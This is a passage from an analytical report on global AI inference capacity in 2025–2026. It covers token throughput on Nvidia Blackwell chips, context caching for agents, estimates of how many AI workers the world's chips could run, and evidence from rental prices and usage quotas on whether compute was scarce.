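| Count only GB200 and GB300 chips | × 0.44 | 270 billion |
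| Use their 4-bit speed | × 2.4 | 660 billion |
| Count only the output, one token in nine | ÷ 9 | 73 billion |
| Add attention and the limits of memory bandwidth | ÷ 2 | 36 billion |
| Adjust to real test results | ÷ 1.8 | 20 billion |

Restricting the estimate to Blackwell racks matters less than it seems to, because their 4-bit speed more than makes up for the chips left out. By far the largest reduction comes from excluding input tokens, which the chips process but users don't receive as new text.

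Nearly all of the next step comes from attention. A GB200 rack spends roughly 1.5 ms on arithmetic for each request, and the parameters account for only 0.8 ms of that. The last step is close to what the 65% arithmetic efficiency alone would produce, which fits with arithmetic being the main limit for short requests.

For requests with 128,000 input tokens, dividing the same 660 billion by 129 instead of 9 gives 5.1 billion output tokens a second. Attention and real-world losses then reduce this by a factor of 10, compared with 3.6 for short requests.

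Dividing the total token count by 660 billion gives a single utilisation figure for each kind of request, 27% for the short ones and 10% for the longest. Applying either figure to the other kind of request would produce an error of almost a factor of three, even with the right number of input tokens.

### Larger models and longer number formats

When Epoch AI made its estimate, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It scored 152, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Closed models have since moved well ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

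The most capable models are probably larger, which would reduce the number of tokens the same chips could produce. Developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes, so Epoch AI compared prices. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot charges little more than its costs. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost almost four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6. If cost were proportional to computation, the Blackwell racks could produce about 5 billion tokens a second from GPT-5.5 instead of 20 billion. This figure is very rough because it depends on two guesses about profit margins.

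Open models have grown too. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.6, leaving out attention. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a single B200 server. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, which they believe is in the same range as Anthropic's largest models.

The number format also affects the result. With Kimi K2.6's parameters at 8 bits, a GB200 rack would need about 2.3 ms of arithmetic for each short request instead of 1.5 ms, which would cut its maximum output by about a third. GB300 racks would lose more, because their 4-bit speed is three times their 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's estimate also assumes that the chips can run Kimi K2.6's parameters, which are 4-bit whole numbers, at the rated speed for 4-bit floating-point numbers. If the software has to convert them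 to a longer format first, the chips lose some of that speed, though the test runs should reflect part of the loss.

### Speed for each user

Serving more people at once increases a chip's total output but slows each answer. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* compares an overloaded chip's output to ChatGPT with a bad stutter. Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens a second is near the low end of the speeds it found in spot checks of commercial services. GPT-5.5 ran at about 30–35, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40–45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50–60.

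A higher minimum speed per user would reduce the total, because part of each decoding step takes the same time for any large batch. At 30% of the rated bandwidth, reading Kimi K2.6's parameters takes 2.9 ms, and the extra delay adds 5 ms. If each step writes one token per user, it can last 29 ms at 35 tokens a second, which leaves about 21 ms for work that grows with the batch. At 100 tokens a second, it can last only 10 ms, which leaves about 2 ms. Speculative decoding eases this limit because it lets one step produce several tokens per user.

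Users also care how long they wait for the first token. Quilici and colleagues say that most services for agents keep this delay below 0.2 to 5 seconds for 90% of requests, and that some systems they tested achieved high output only by making users wait much longer. Artificial Analysis therefore sets limits for both the delay and the output speed in its AA-AgentPerf benchmark. A system's highest published output may come from settings that no interactive service would use.

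### Reusing the stored context

Epoch AI treated each request as separate, so its estimate includes the compute needed to process every input from scratch. This doesn't describe agents well. A coding agent might edit a file, run a test and read the result, and at each step it sends the model the whole session history plus a few new lines. If the KV cache from the previous step is still in memory, the model only has to process the new lines.

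SemiAnalysis's *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* is based on 393 recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Quilici and colleagues found that more than 95% of the input could come from the cache. If 5% of a median request is new, the model has to process about 7,100 tokens, or 16 for each token it generates. That is between Epoch AI's two shorter request sizes, although the model still has to attend to a much longer context for each token. The sessions all come from SemiAnalysis's staff, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

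Epoch AI's figures can also be used to estimate how much reuse could help. Suppose reading the input cost nothing, and the chips only had to read a 4.5 GB cache for each token they wrote. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, a rack could do this about 38,000 times a second:

576 TB/s × 0.3 ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 38,000 tokens per second

The 48,000 racks could generate 1.8 billion tokens a second, or about 5.5 billion if speculative decoding tripled their output. Epoch AI's figure of 500 million already includes speculative decoding, so perfect reuse would raise it at most 11-fold, to about 5.5 billion. Real agents would gain less because they produce some new input. Long contexts would still take several times as much hardware time as short ones.

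Reuse also requires enough memory. After storing the model, a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 caches of 128,000 tokens each. An agent's cache takes up memory even while the agent waits for a test to finish. When the fast memory on the chips fills up, the operator can move caches to the server's slower ordinary memory, or delete them and process the text again later.

Quilici and colleagues measured this effect on two servers that differ mainly in memory size. A B300 server running DeepSeek V4 Pro for 384 agents already had 91% of the input in its fast memory. A B200 server with 196 agents had only 73% there and nearly 20% in ordinary memory. The two chips count as the same number of H100e, but the B300 server held almost twice as many tokens.

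Poor software can waste much of the benefit of caching. In one GB200 setup that Quilici and colleagues tested with the model MiniMax M3, each group of chips kept a separate cache. If a 300,000-token session came back to a different group, that group had to process all of it again. Only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, when 96% could have.

### Capacity for agents

The Inference Performance Index assumes almost complete reuse, with all but about 1,000 of the roughly 263,000 tokens in each request already in the cache. A chip's score reflects its arithmetic, memory, links to other chips and support for short number formats. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agents had grown much faster than 8-bit speed, which rose 2.6-fold.

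Kimi K2.6 illustrates why newer chips do so well on this workload, although the index may not be based on that model. A cache of 262,000 tokens takes up about 9.2 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of fast memory, which leaves room for 68 caches after storing the model at 4 bits, or between eight and nine per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB and spreads one copy of the model over 72 chips, which leaves room for about 2,200 caches, or 30 per chip. Memory size alone would therefore give the GB300 an advantage of about 3.6 times. Its advantage in the index is eight times, and the rest presumably comes from faster memory, faster links and 4-bit arithmetic.

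World capacity grew so quickly because Blackwell chips' share of the stock's rated speed rose from a minority to half within the year. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the B300 and GB300 provided about 47% of all agent capacity in mid-2026, the B200 and GB200 26%, and Google's TPU v7 14%. All other chips together provided the remaining 13%, including all of Nvidia's Hoppers, Amazon's Trainiums, and AMD's and Huawei's chips.

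The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold growth is 4.2 to 5.1, but this covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type makers had sold, not errors in the index itself. If software used a smaller share of Blackwell chips' potential than of older chips' potential, the true growth would be lower.

In May, Epoch AI had projected slower growth. It expected the number of Kimi K2.6 tokens the world could produce to rise about 3.4-fold a year, in line with its estimate at the time for growth in arithmetic speed. Total memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year. For the long requests in that projection, which the chips had to process from scratch, arithmetic was the main limit. The index gives more weight to memory, so the same new chips raise it more.

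The estimates of 20 billion and 500 million tokens a second are also based on a stock that has since grown. Blackwell chips sold by mid-2026 came to about 16 million H100e, almost twice the 8.5 million in Epoch AI's estimate. If the newer chips perform as well as the older ones, the mid-2026 total could produce about 38 billion Kimi K2.6 tokens a second for short requests and 900 million for the longest. These figures assume that all the chips sold have been installed.

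## From tokens to numbers of AI workers

One common method compares the computing power of AI chips with that of the human brain. By this method, the chips working at the end of 2025 could match 160,000 to 1.6 billion brains, depending on how much computation a brain does. Analysts also use three other methods to convert total computing power into a number of AI workers. They compare the computation needed to train a model with that needed to run it, divide the supply of tokens by the number one worker needs, or add agents to a real system until it slows down. The results are hard to compare because each method counts something different, such as brains, running copies of a model or full-time jobs.

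### Comparing chips with brains

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the work, he judged it "more likely than not" that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities. One of his methods, which models how neurons signal to each other and how the brain learns, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

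If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025:

16 million × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s

That matches 16 million brains if each brain's computing power is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 160,000 if it is 10¹⁷ and 1.6 billion if it is 10¹³. It matches 16,000 at 10¹⁸, the median that AI Impacts used in its older calculation.

These numbers are of little use for judging present models. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do everything a brain does with the right software, which nobody has written. Existing models also use far less arithmetic. At 35 tokens a second, Kimi K2.6 performs about 2.2 × 10¹² operations a second on its parameters, roughly 1/450 of Carlsmith's central figure. It writes faster than any person but can't do many things that people find easy, so its computing needs are a poor guide to how much of a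 person's work it could do.

### What the training hardware could run

Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough hardware to run a very large number of copies. For a language model, the reasoning has three steps:

1. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text: 2 to predict the token and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters.
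2. Running the finished model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.
3. In the time it took to train the model, the same hardware could therefore process three times as many tokens as the training text contained.

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger model needs proportionally more computing power to train and to run. The number of copies still tends to rise with each generation, since developers usually train larger models on more text.

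Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then process about 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for 150,000 copies at 35 tokens a second or 390,000 at 10 words a second. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a similar estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 words a second, and 3 million copies of GPT-5 on the chips that trained it. The essay also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected the training clusters of about 2027 to run "millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed.

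Dean's projections for *AI 2027* allow a rough check of that claim. He projected a training run of about a year, ending in March 2027 and using 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a model with roughly 10 trillion active parameters. Each token would take 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the same hardware could process 10¹⁵ tokens in a year, or 32 million a second. That is enough to run about 900,000 copies at 35 tokens a second, somewhat fewer than the millions Amodei claimed.

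The estimate of 900,000 copies depends on chips running a model as efficiently as they train it. This is optimistic, because decode usually leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle than training does. If chips were only a third as efficient at running the model, the estimate would fall to 300,000 copies. Each copy also has to read its input, which leaves less capacity for writing.

Developers have more hardware than a single training run uses. OpenAI, for instance, has used most of its research computing power for experiments. A company whose AI could do most remote work could also use its earnings to rent more chips. But competitors might refuse to give up their chips, and governments might restrict access on security grounds. The hardware used for a training run is therefore more useful as a rough minimum for how much AI a leading developer could run than as an estimate of how much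 the world could run.

### Streams are not workers

The token method starts from the number of tokens that chips can produce per second. Dividing that by the speed of one stream, which is one copy of a model writing continuously, gives the number of streams the chips can run. The next table shows the results for Kimi K2.6 on all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates of token output and a speed of 35 tokens a second per stream.

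| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Streams |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

A stream can run for all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. By hours alone, 14 million streams equal about 60 million employees. But demand for AI varies over the day, and cloud companies keep spare capacity for busy periods.

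*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) allows for both effects. It assumes a 40-hour week, 50% use of the available capacity, and 57.6 million output tokens a month for each AI employee, which is 100 tokens per second over a 160-hour working month. With these assumptions, Epoch AI's token supply would support about 460 million AI employees for the shortest requests and 11 million for the longest.

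The article's own estimate for early 2026 is 6.8 million AI employees. One of its three methods divides the AI providers' combined revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the monthly cost of an AI employee. Revenue reflects how much AI work customers buy rather than how much the chips could do, so this method should give a lower number than one based on chip capacity whenever chips stand idle or do other work.

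Failed attempts reduce the number of workers further. If an agent succeeds half the time and starts again after each failure, it needs two attempts on average to finish a task. Many agents also check and revise their work, or try several solutions at once. In *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, Lee describes experiments at the Korean university KAIST with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model. An agent that repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers used 136.5 times as much GPU energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. Lee also cites research showing that the same model's token use on the same problem can vary 30-fold.

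Human supervision can also limit the number of AI workers, however many chips are available. If a person needs 15 minutes to check AI work that would have taken a human an hour, one full-time supervisor can keep up with only four AI workers. At that rate, 11 million AI workers would need almost 3 million supervisors.

More computing power doesn't help with tasks a model cannot do at all. A count of AI workers therefore applies only to tasks the model can complete, and it would be a mistake to add that count to the human workforce as if AI workers could take any job.

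### How many workers OpenAI could deploy

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025) applies the token method to OpenAI. It gives a median estimate of 7 million "human-equivalent" workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The article estimates OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first starts from hardware. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for inference, which could perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day at 5–30% utilisation. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from use:

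4 billion ChatGPT messages × 4,000 tokens × 1.25 for other customers = 20 trillion tokens a day

Combining the two gives a median of 19 trillion. Google reported about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, which suggests that the estimate is the right order of magnitude, though the comparison is loose because Google's figure probably includes input tokens.

The next step is to decide how many tokens a person's working day is worth. Epoch AI uses two very different answers:

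- People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought, OpenAI could deploy 80 million workers.
- METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long people need for the same tasks, provides a more direct comparison. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight such hours would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

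The median of 7 million is near the middle of the METR-based range. This seems reasonable because METR's tasks, unlike thinking speed, measure finished work. However, the tasks cover only software, and models need far fewer tokens for some other work. Epoch AI gives translation as an example.

The published versions of the estimate don't fully agree. The abstract by Denain and colleagues refers to "tens of millions" of workers, but the article's result is 7 million. The article also describes a brain-based estimate of about 100,000 workers as 500 times smaller than its own, though 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. The abstract's figure and the 500-fold comparison would both fit a median of around 50 million, so they may come from an earlier draft.

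The brain-based figure also assumes that each simulated brain runs 24 hours a day. If each ran for eight hours a day, the same computation would support about 350,000 of them, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

OpenAI's hardware has grown since the article appeared. Epoch AI later estimated that the company had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about half served users. At the article's ratio of workers to chips, that would be about 13 million workers.

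### How many tokens a working day needs

Estimates of the tokens needed for a day's work vary even more widely than the two in Epoch AI's article. SemiAnalysis's examples of analyst work with Claude Opus 4.7, such as building financial models and charts, suggest that doing what a person would do in eight hours takes 7 to 30 million tokens. Nearly all of these are input tokens that the model has already read. In the coding sessions behind SemiAnalysis's benchmark, the median request had about 320 input tokens for every output token. If analyst work has similar proportions, only about 47,000 of every 15 million tokens would be output.

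The table combines each estimate with Epoch AI's supply figure for the longest requests, which is 500 million output tokens a second, or 43 trillion a day. The calculation assumes that the chips are always busy and that every attempt succeeds.

| Basis for the estimate | Output tokens per working day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst work with Claude Opus 4.7 (very rough) | 47,000 | 920 million |
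| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 180 million |
| METR tasks, low end | 800,000 | 54 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees* | 2.9 million | 15 million |
| METR tasks, high end | 8 million | 5.4 million |

The result varies 170-fold on the same hardware. Part of this range reflects real differences between kinds of work, and part comes from uncertainty about the ratio of input to output tokens. Longer projects could need even more tokens per day than METR's one-hour tasks, because the agent has to plan, keep track of more context and recover from its mistakes.

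Confusing total tokens with output tokens would cause an even larger error. Dividing the 43 trillion output tokens by 15 million total tokens per day gives 2.9 million workers instead of 920 million. Reports of agents' token use can lead to the same mistake because they may count prompts as well as output. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the latest weekly average, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts.

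### Measuring agents on real systems

One benchmark avoids some of these conversions by running agents on actual hardware. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 steps. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens and reach 131,000. The test doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses a target for speed or delay, then narrows down the highest number the system can sustain.

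For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets are:

| Level | Minimum output speed for 75% of requests | Maximum wait for the first token, for 95% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

Artificial Analysis divides the number of agents by the power that the accelerators draw during the test. Multiplying the result by the total power of the world's accelerators gives an estimate of how many agents they could run. The chips sold by the end of 2025 had a combined rated power of about 12 GW, so every 1,000 agents per megawatt would correspond to about 12 million agents worldwide.

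That calculation could be wrong for three reasons. The benchmark measures only the power used by the GPU and its memory, so multiplying by the 30 GW that whole sites need would overstate the number of agents by a factor of 2.5. Even 12 GW, the chips' rated power, is probably too high, because chips usually draw less. Newer chips also support far more agents per megawatt than older ones, so a result for one chip doesn't apply to a mixed stock.

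The benchmark's comparisons between chips are also uneven. NVIDIA tuned the software for its own B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and AMD systems itself and warns that these systems may have more room to improve.

The two servers that Quilici and colleagues tested with DeepSeek V4 Pro allow a rough calculation with actual counts. An eight-GPU B300 server ran 384 agents, or 48 per chip, and a B200 server ran 196, or 24.5 per chip. At those rates:

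1.5 million GB300s × 48 + 1.9 million GB200s × 24.5 ≈ 120 million agents

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because neither run necessarily used the most agents the server could support at an acceptable speed. The GB200 and GB300 chips also sit in 72-chip racks, which can behave differently from small servers.

Benchmarks like these count sessions rather than finished tasks, so an agent that takes 200 steps and fails counts as much as one that succeeds. Sessions also include time when the agent waits for a program to run, which is one reason a server can support more agents than continuous streams.

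Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many GB300-equivalent chips the industry could make, then used benchmark results to estimate how many agents those chips could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

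Even 33 million agents running continuously would work as many hours as about 140 million people on 40-hour weeks. Li and Bye point out that slow data-centre construction could delay the use of these chips. Companies will also need some of them for training and research.

### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

The same chips can run many copies of a model slowly or fewer copies quickly, depending on the batch size. Dean illustrates the two extremes with 1,000 hypothetical 2027 inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and 720 TB per second of bandwidth. They run a 10-trillion-parameter model, which takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter.

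In the slow setup, every chip holds its own copy of the parameters. With 1.8 TB set aside for other purposes, each chip has 11 TB left for context, enough for 440 users with 20,000 tokens each. The chip reads about 16 TB per step, so each user gets 45 tokens a second (720 TB per second ÷ 16 TB). In the fast setup, ten chips share one copy of the parameters, serve only ten users, and read 5.3 TB per step.

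| | Slow setup | Fast setup |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Total tokens per second | 20 million | 1.35 million |

The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls by a factor of 15. In counts like these, a "copy" can serve one user while sharing its parameters with hundreds of other copies. The estimate for the fast setup is also optimistic, because it leaves out any delay from the links between chips.

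The better choice depends on how easily agents can divide the work. For a million separate customer requests, the slow setup finishes about 15 times sooner. A research project may contain steps that must happen in order, which extra copies can't speed up. If one copy must do 10% of a project in sequence and the rest can be split perfectly, the fast setup finishes about 30 times sooner, despite its lower total output. In this idealised example, the fast setup finishes sooner whenever more than about 0.003% of the project is sequential.

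Dividing work among many agents adds further overhead. In a July 2026 report that Epoch AI summarises, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if they couldn't divide, coordinate and recombine their work effectively. Counting them as millions of independent scientists would then exaggerate their effect.

Dean chose a middle course for his scenario, projecting that in early 2027 the leading AI company would use 6% of its computing power to run 300,000 research assistants at 230 tokens a second each, about 20 times human thinking speed. By the end of the year, it would run 600,000 at 430 tokens a second. His summary instead gives a million copies at 500 words a second, about 2.6 times as much total output. The rise during 2027 also depends on the model shrinking from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters while becoming far more capable. Dean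 expects this because AI would by then be doing the research, so the later figures depend on that assumption as well as on the hardware.

### Which assumption changes the answer most

Dividing each count by the amount of hardware it is based on makes the methods easier to compare. For the copies on training hardware, Dean's projections imply that the training run used about 1.9 million H100e.

| What the estimate counts | Hardware (million H100e) | Count | Count per million H100e |
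|---|---|---|---|
| Brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 16 | 16 million | 1 million |
| Copies on training hardware, 2027 | 1.9 | 900,000 | 0.5 million |
| Kimi K2.6 streams, short requests | 8.5 | 570 million | 67 million |
| Kimi K2.6 streams, longest requests | 8.5 | 14 million | 1.7 million |
| Coding agents, scaled up from two servers | 8.5 | 120 million | 14 million |
| OpenAI's digital workers | 0.48 | 7 million | 15 million |
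| Dean's research assistants, early 2027 | 0.4 | 300,000 | 0.75 million |

Dean's 300,000 assistants would think at 20 times human speed, so they would do as much thinking as 6 million at human speed. That is 15 million human-speed assistants per million H100e, which matches Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI. The match is partly a coincidence, because Dean assumed a much larger model and more specialised chips.

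Brain-based counts depend overwhelmingly on the estimate of the brain's computing power, whose range changes the answer 10,000-fold. In token-based counts, the number of output tokens per working day has the largest effect, changing the count 170-fold in the examples above. The length of each request changes the supply of tokens 40-fold. These two ranges shouldn't be multiplied, because the work with the fewest output tokens also had some of the longest inputs, so the two effects partly cancel.

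By comparison, the amount of hardware is well known. Chips sold by the end of 2025 total roughly 18 to 22 million H100e, and the estimated number of workers varies by a factor of only 1.2 across that range. Assuming a one-quarter rather than a two-quarter installation delay changes the estimate by a factor of 1.3. A better chip count would therefore narrow the range of worker estimates only slightly. Records from many occupations of how many tokens agents use per accepted piece of work would narrow it much more.

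The number of workers also depends on the choice of model, which is why Li and Bye get millions of frontier agents but billions of cheaper ones. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cost also reflects hardware prices and profit margins, so it doesn't track computation exactly. But if the computation needed fell by only about 3.6-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same chips could run about 3.6 times as many workers of a fixed ability a year later.

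## Whether computing capacity limits AI use today

Computing capacity limits AI use if adding chips would lead people to use more AI at today's prices. Analysts can't test this directly, so they compare the number of tokens people use with the number the chips could produce, and look for signs of shortage such as quotas, closed sign-ups and rising rents for old hardware. In 2026 the token counts suggested plenty of spare capacity, but the rents and quotas suggested a shortage for most of the year.

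### Comparing demand with supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI gathered several measures of demand:

- Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products.
- Exponential View, a technology research firm, estimated that all AI providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.
- If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

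The figures for Google and the world probably include input tokens, while the figure for engineers counts only output. Mixing the two can change the conclusion. Epoch AI wrote that the chips could serve all 5 billion tokens a second, at least for short and medium-length requests. It appears to have left out long requests because it compared the 5 billion with output alone, which falls to 500 million tokens a second when requests are long. But the chips would also process 128 input tokens for each output token. The table compares totals that include both input and output, for Kimi K2.6 running on the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025.

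| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Supply, input and output (tokens per second) | Share needed for Google's tokens | Share needed for the world's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 180 billion | 0.7% | 3% |
| 25,000 | 160 billion | 0.8% | 3% |
| 128,000 | 65 billion | 2% | 8% |

On this basis, the chips could have handled the world's tokens about 12 times over, even if every request had been long.

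The estimate for engineers describes possible demand, not current use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. With 25 input tokens for every output token, that is about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI applied both rates to the 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily:

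30 million × 47% × 1 million ≈ 14 trillion tokens a day ≈ 160 million a second

30 million × 47% × 25 million ≈ 350 trillion tokens a day ≈ 4 billion a second

The higher figure assumes that every engineer spends all of Apple's largest reported allowance on a cheap model. At the price of Claude Opus 4.7, the same money would buy a fifth as many tokens, about 800 million a second.

Epoch AI concluded that the chips would struggle to meet all this demand if requests were long. However, the demand figures assume 25 input tokens per output token, while the supply figure for long requests assumes 128. If the engineers' requests also had 128 input tokens per output token, Meta's total would contain only about 180,000 output tokens per person per day, and Apple's $300 would buy about 7 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Demand would then be between 30 million and 1.1 billion output tokens a second,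 or 6% to 220% of supply. The chips might meet even the highest demand if they reused stored context.

### Why spare tokens can hide a shortage

A token from a small model takes far less computing power than one from a frontier model, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens come from each. Google's total includes search summaries, which may come from small models. The shares in the table are too high if most of the world's tokens come from small models, and too low if many come from models like GPT-5.5, which may cost about four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6.

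The comparison also assumes that every GB200 and GB300 spends all its time serving users. These chips total 8.5 million H100e, but the five frontier labs probably used only about 3 million H100e for inference at the end of 2025. If that hardware had to serve all the world's tokens with models that need four times as much chip time per token as Kimi K2.6, it would be about 30–90% busy, compared with 3–8% in the table. This case is deliberately demanding, since other companies also serve models and many tokens come from models that need less chip time.

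In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI computing power, points out that inference demand peaks while people are awake. Using 90% of capacity on average would therefore leave too little spare for busy hours, so token totals don't rule out a shortage at the leading labs.

Demand also appears to be growing faster than supply. Google's token count and Exponential View's world total have both grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI projected that the supply of Kimi K2.6 tokens would grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, the share of capacity in use would almost triple every year. Demand would catch up with supply in a little over three years if that share started at 3%, or in about five weeks if it started at 90%.

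Tenfold growth in tokens probably overstates the growth in computing needs. Many of the input tokens that agents add take little computation to process because they are already cached. Lower prices have also encouraged use. For example, GPT-4o at launch cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4. Supply for agents has also grown by more than 3.4-fold, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 according to the Inference Performance Index.

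Measuring AI use by revenue avoids counting cheap and expensive tokens alike. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. No company could have expanded its hardware that quickly without taking chips from other uses or other customers.

### Signs of shortage up to October 2026

By May, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Data from Ornn, which tracks rental deals, show a less steady rise. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), H100 and B200 rents fell in the first quarter to about 23% below their January level, then began to recover in April and May.

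The largest increases came later. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by late October, rents had risen 160% since January for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Some coverage gives 143% for the H200, but that figure appears to compare the chip's actual rent with what the rent would have been if the chip had lost value steadily over six years. Rents for the six-year-old A100 also rose. Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age, so these increases are strong evidence that customers wanted more computing power than they could easily get.

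Companies that rent out chips said the same, though they have an interest in doing so. In October, *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* (고) quoted an executive at the cloud company Nebius who expected the company to sell all its 2027 capacity.

AI developers also restricted their customers' use. In late March, some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would reach these limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as its coding agent, Codex, reached four million developers a week.

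In September OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes this to demand for OpenAI's new model, Astra. The pause is clearer evidence of a shortage than a quota would be, because the company turned away people willing to pay its highest subscription price.

Some other changes are harder to interpret. In a notice quoted by Reece (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 September it would raise the standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%. This replaced a temporary 50% increase, so users' allowance fell by 17% (1.25 ÷ 1.5 = 0.83) but remained above the old standard.

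OpenAI later combined the limits for ChatGPT and Codex. It also corrected what an employee called a "billing mistake" in how it measured use of GPT-6.2. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that subscribers could reach their limits up to 40% faster as a result, which means up to 29% less use for the same fee. Either a shortage of chips or losses on heavy users could explain such a change.

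### Falling rents in November

By the end of November the rental market had weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Ornn's price for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October. The H200's price had fallen 16% and the B200's about 9% since early November. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 to $10–12 per GPU-hour.

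These declines reversed only part of the year's increase. If prices peaked at or above their late-October levels, an H200 still cost at least 2.2 times as much to rent as in January, and a B200 about twice as much.

Analysts disagree about what the SpaceX price cut means. SemiAnalysis saw signs of a broader cooldown. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to those of large customers such as Anthropic and Google. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising for large ones. Musk has a financial interest in that claim, but if true, it would explain how small renters could find spare chips while the largest labs still wanted more.

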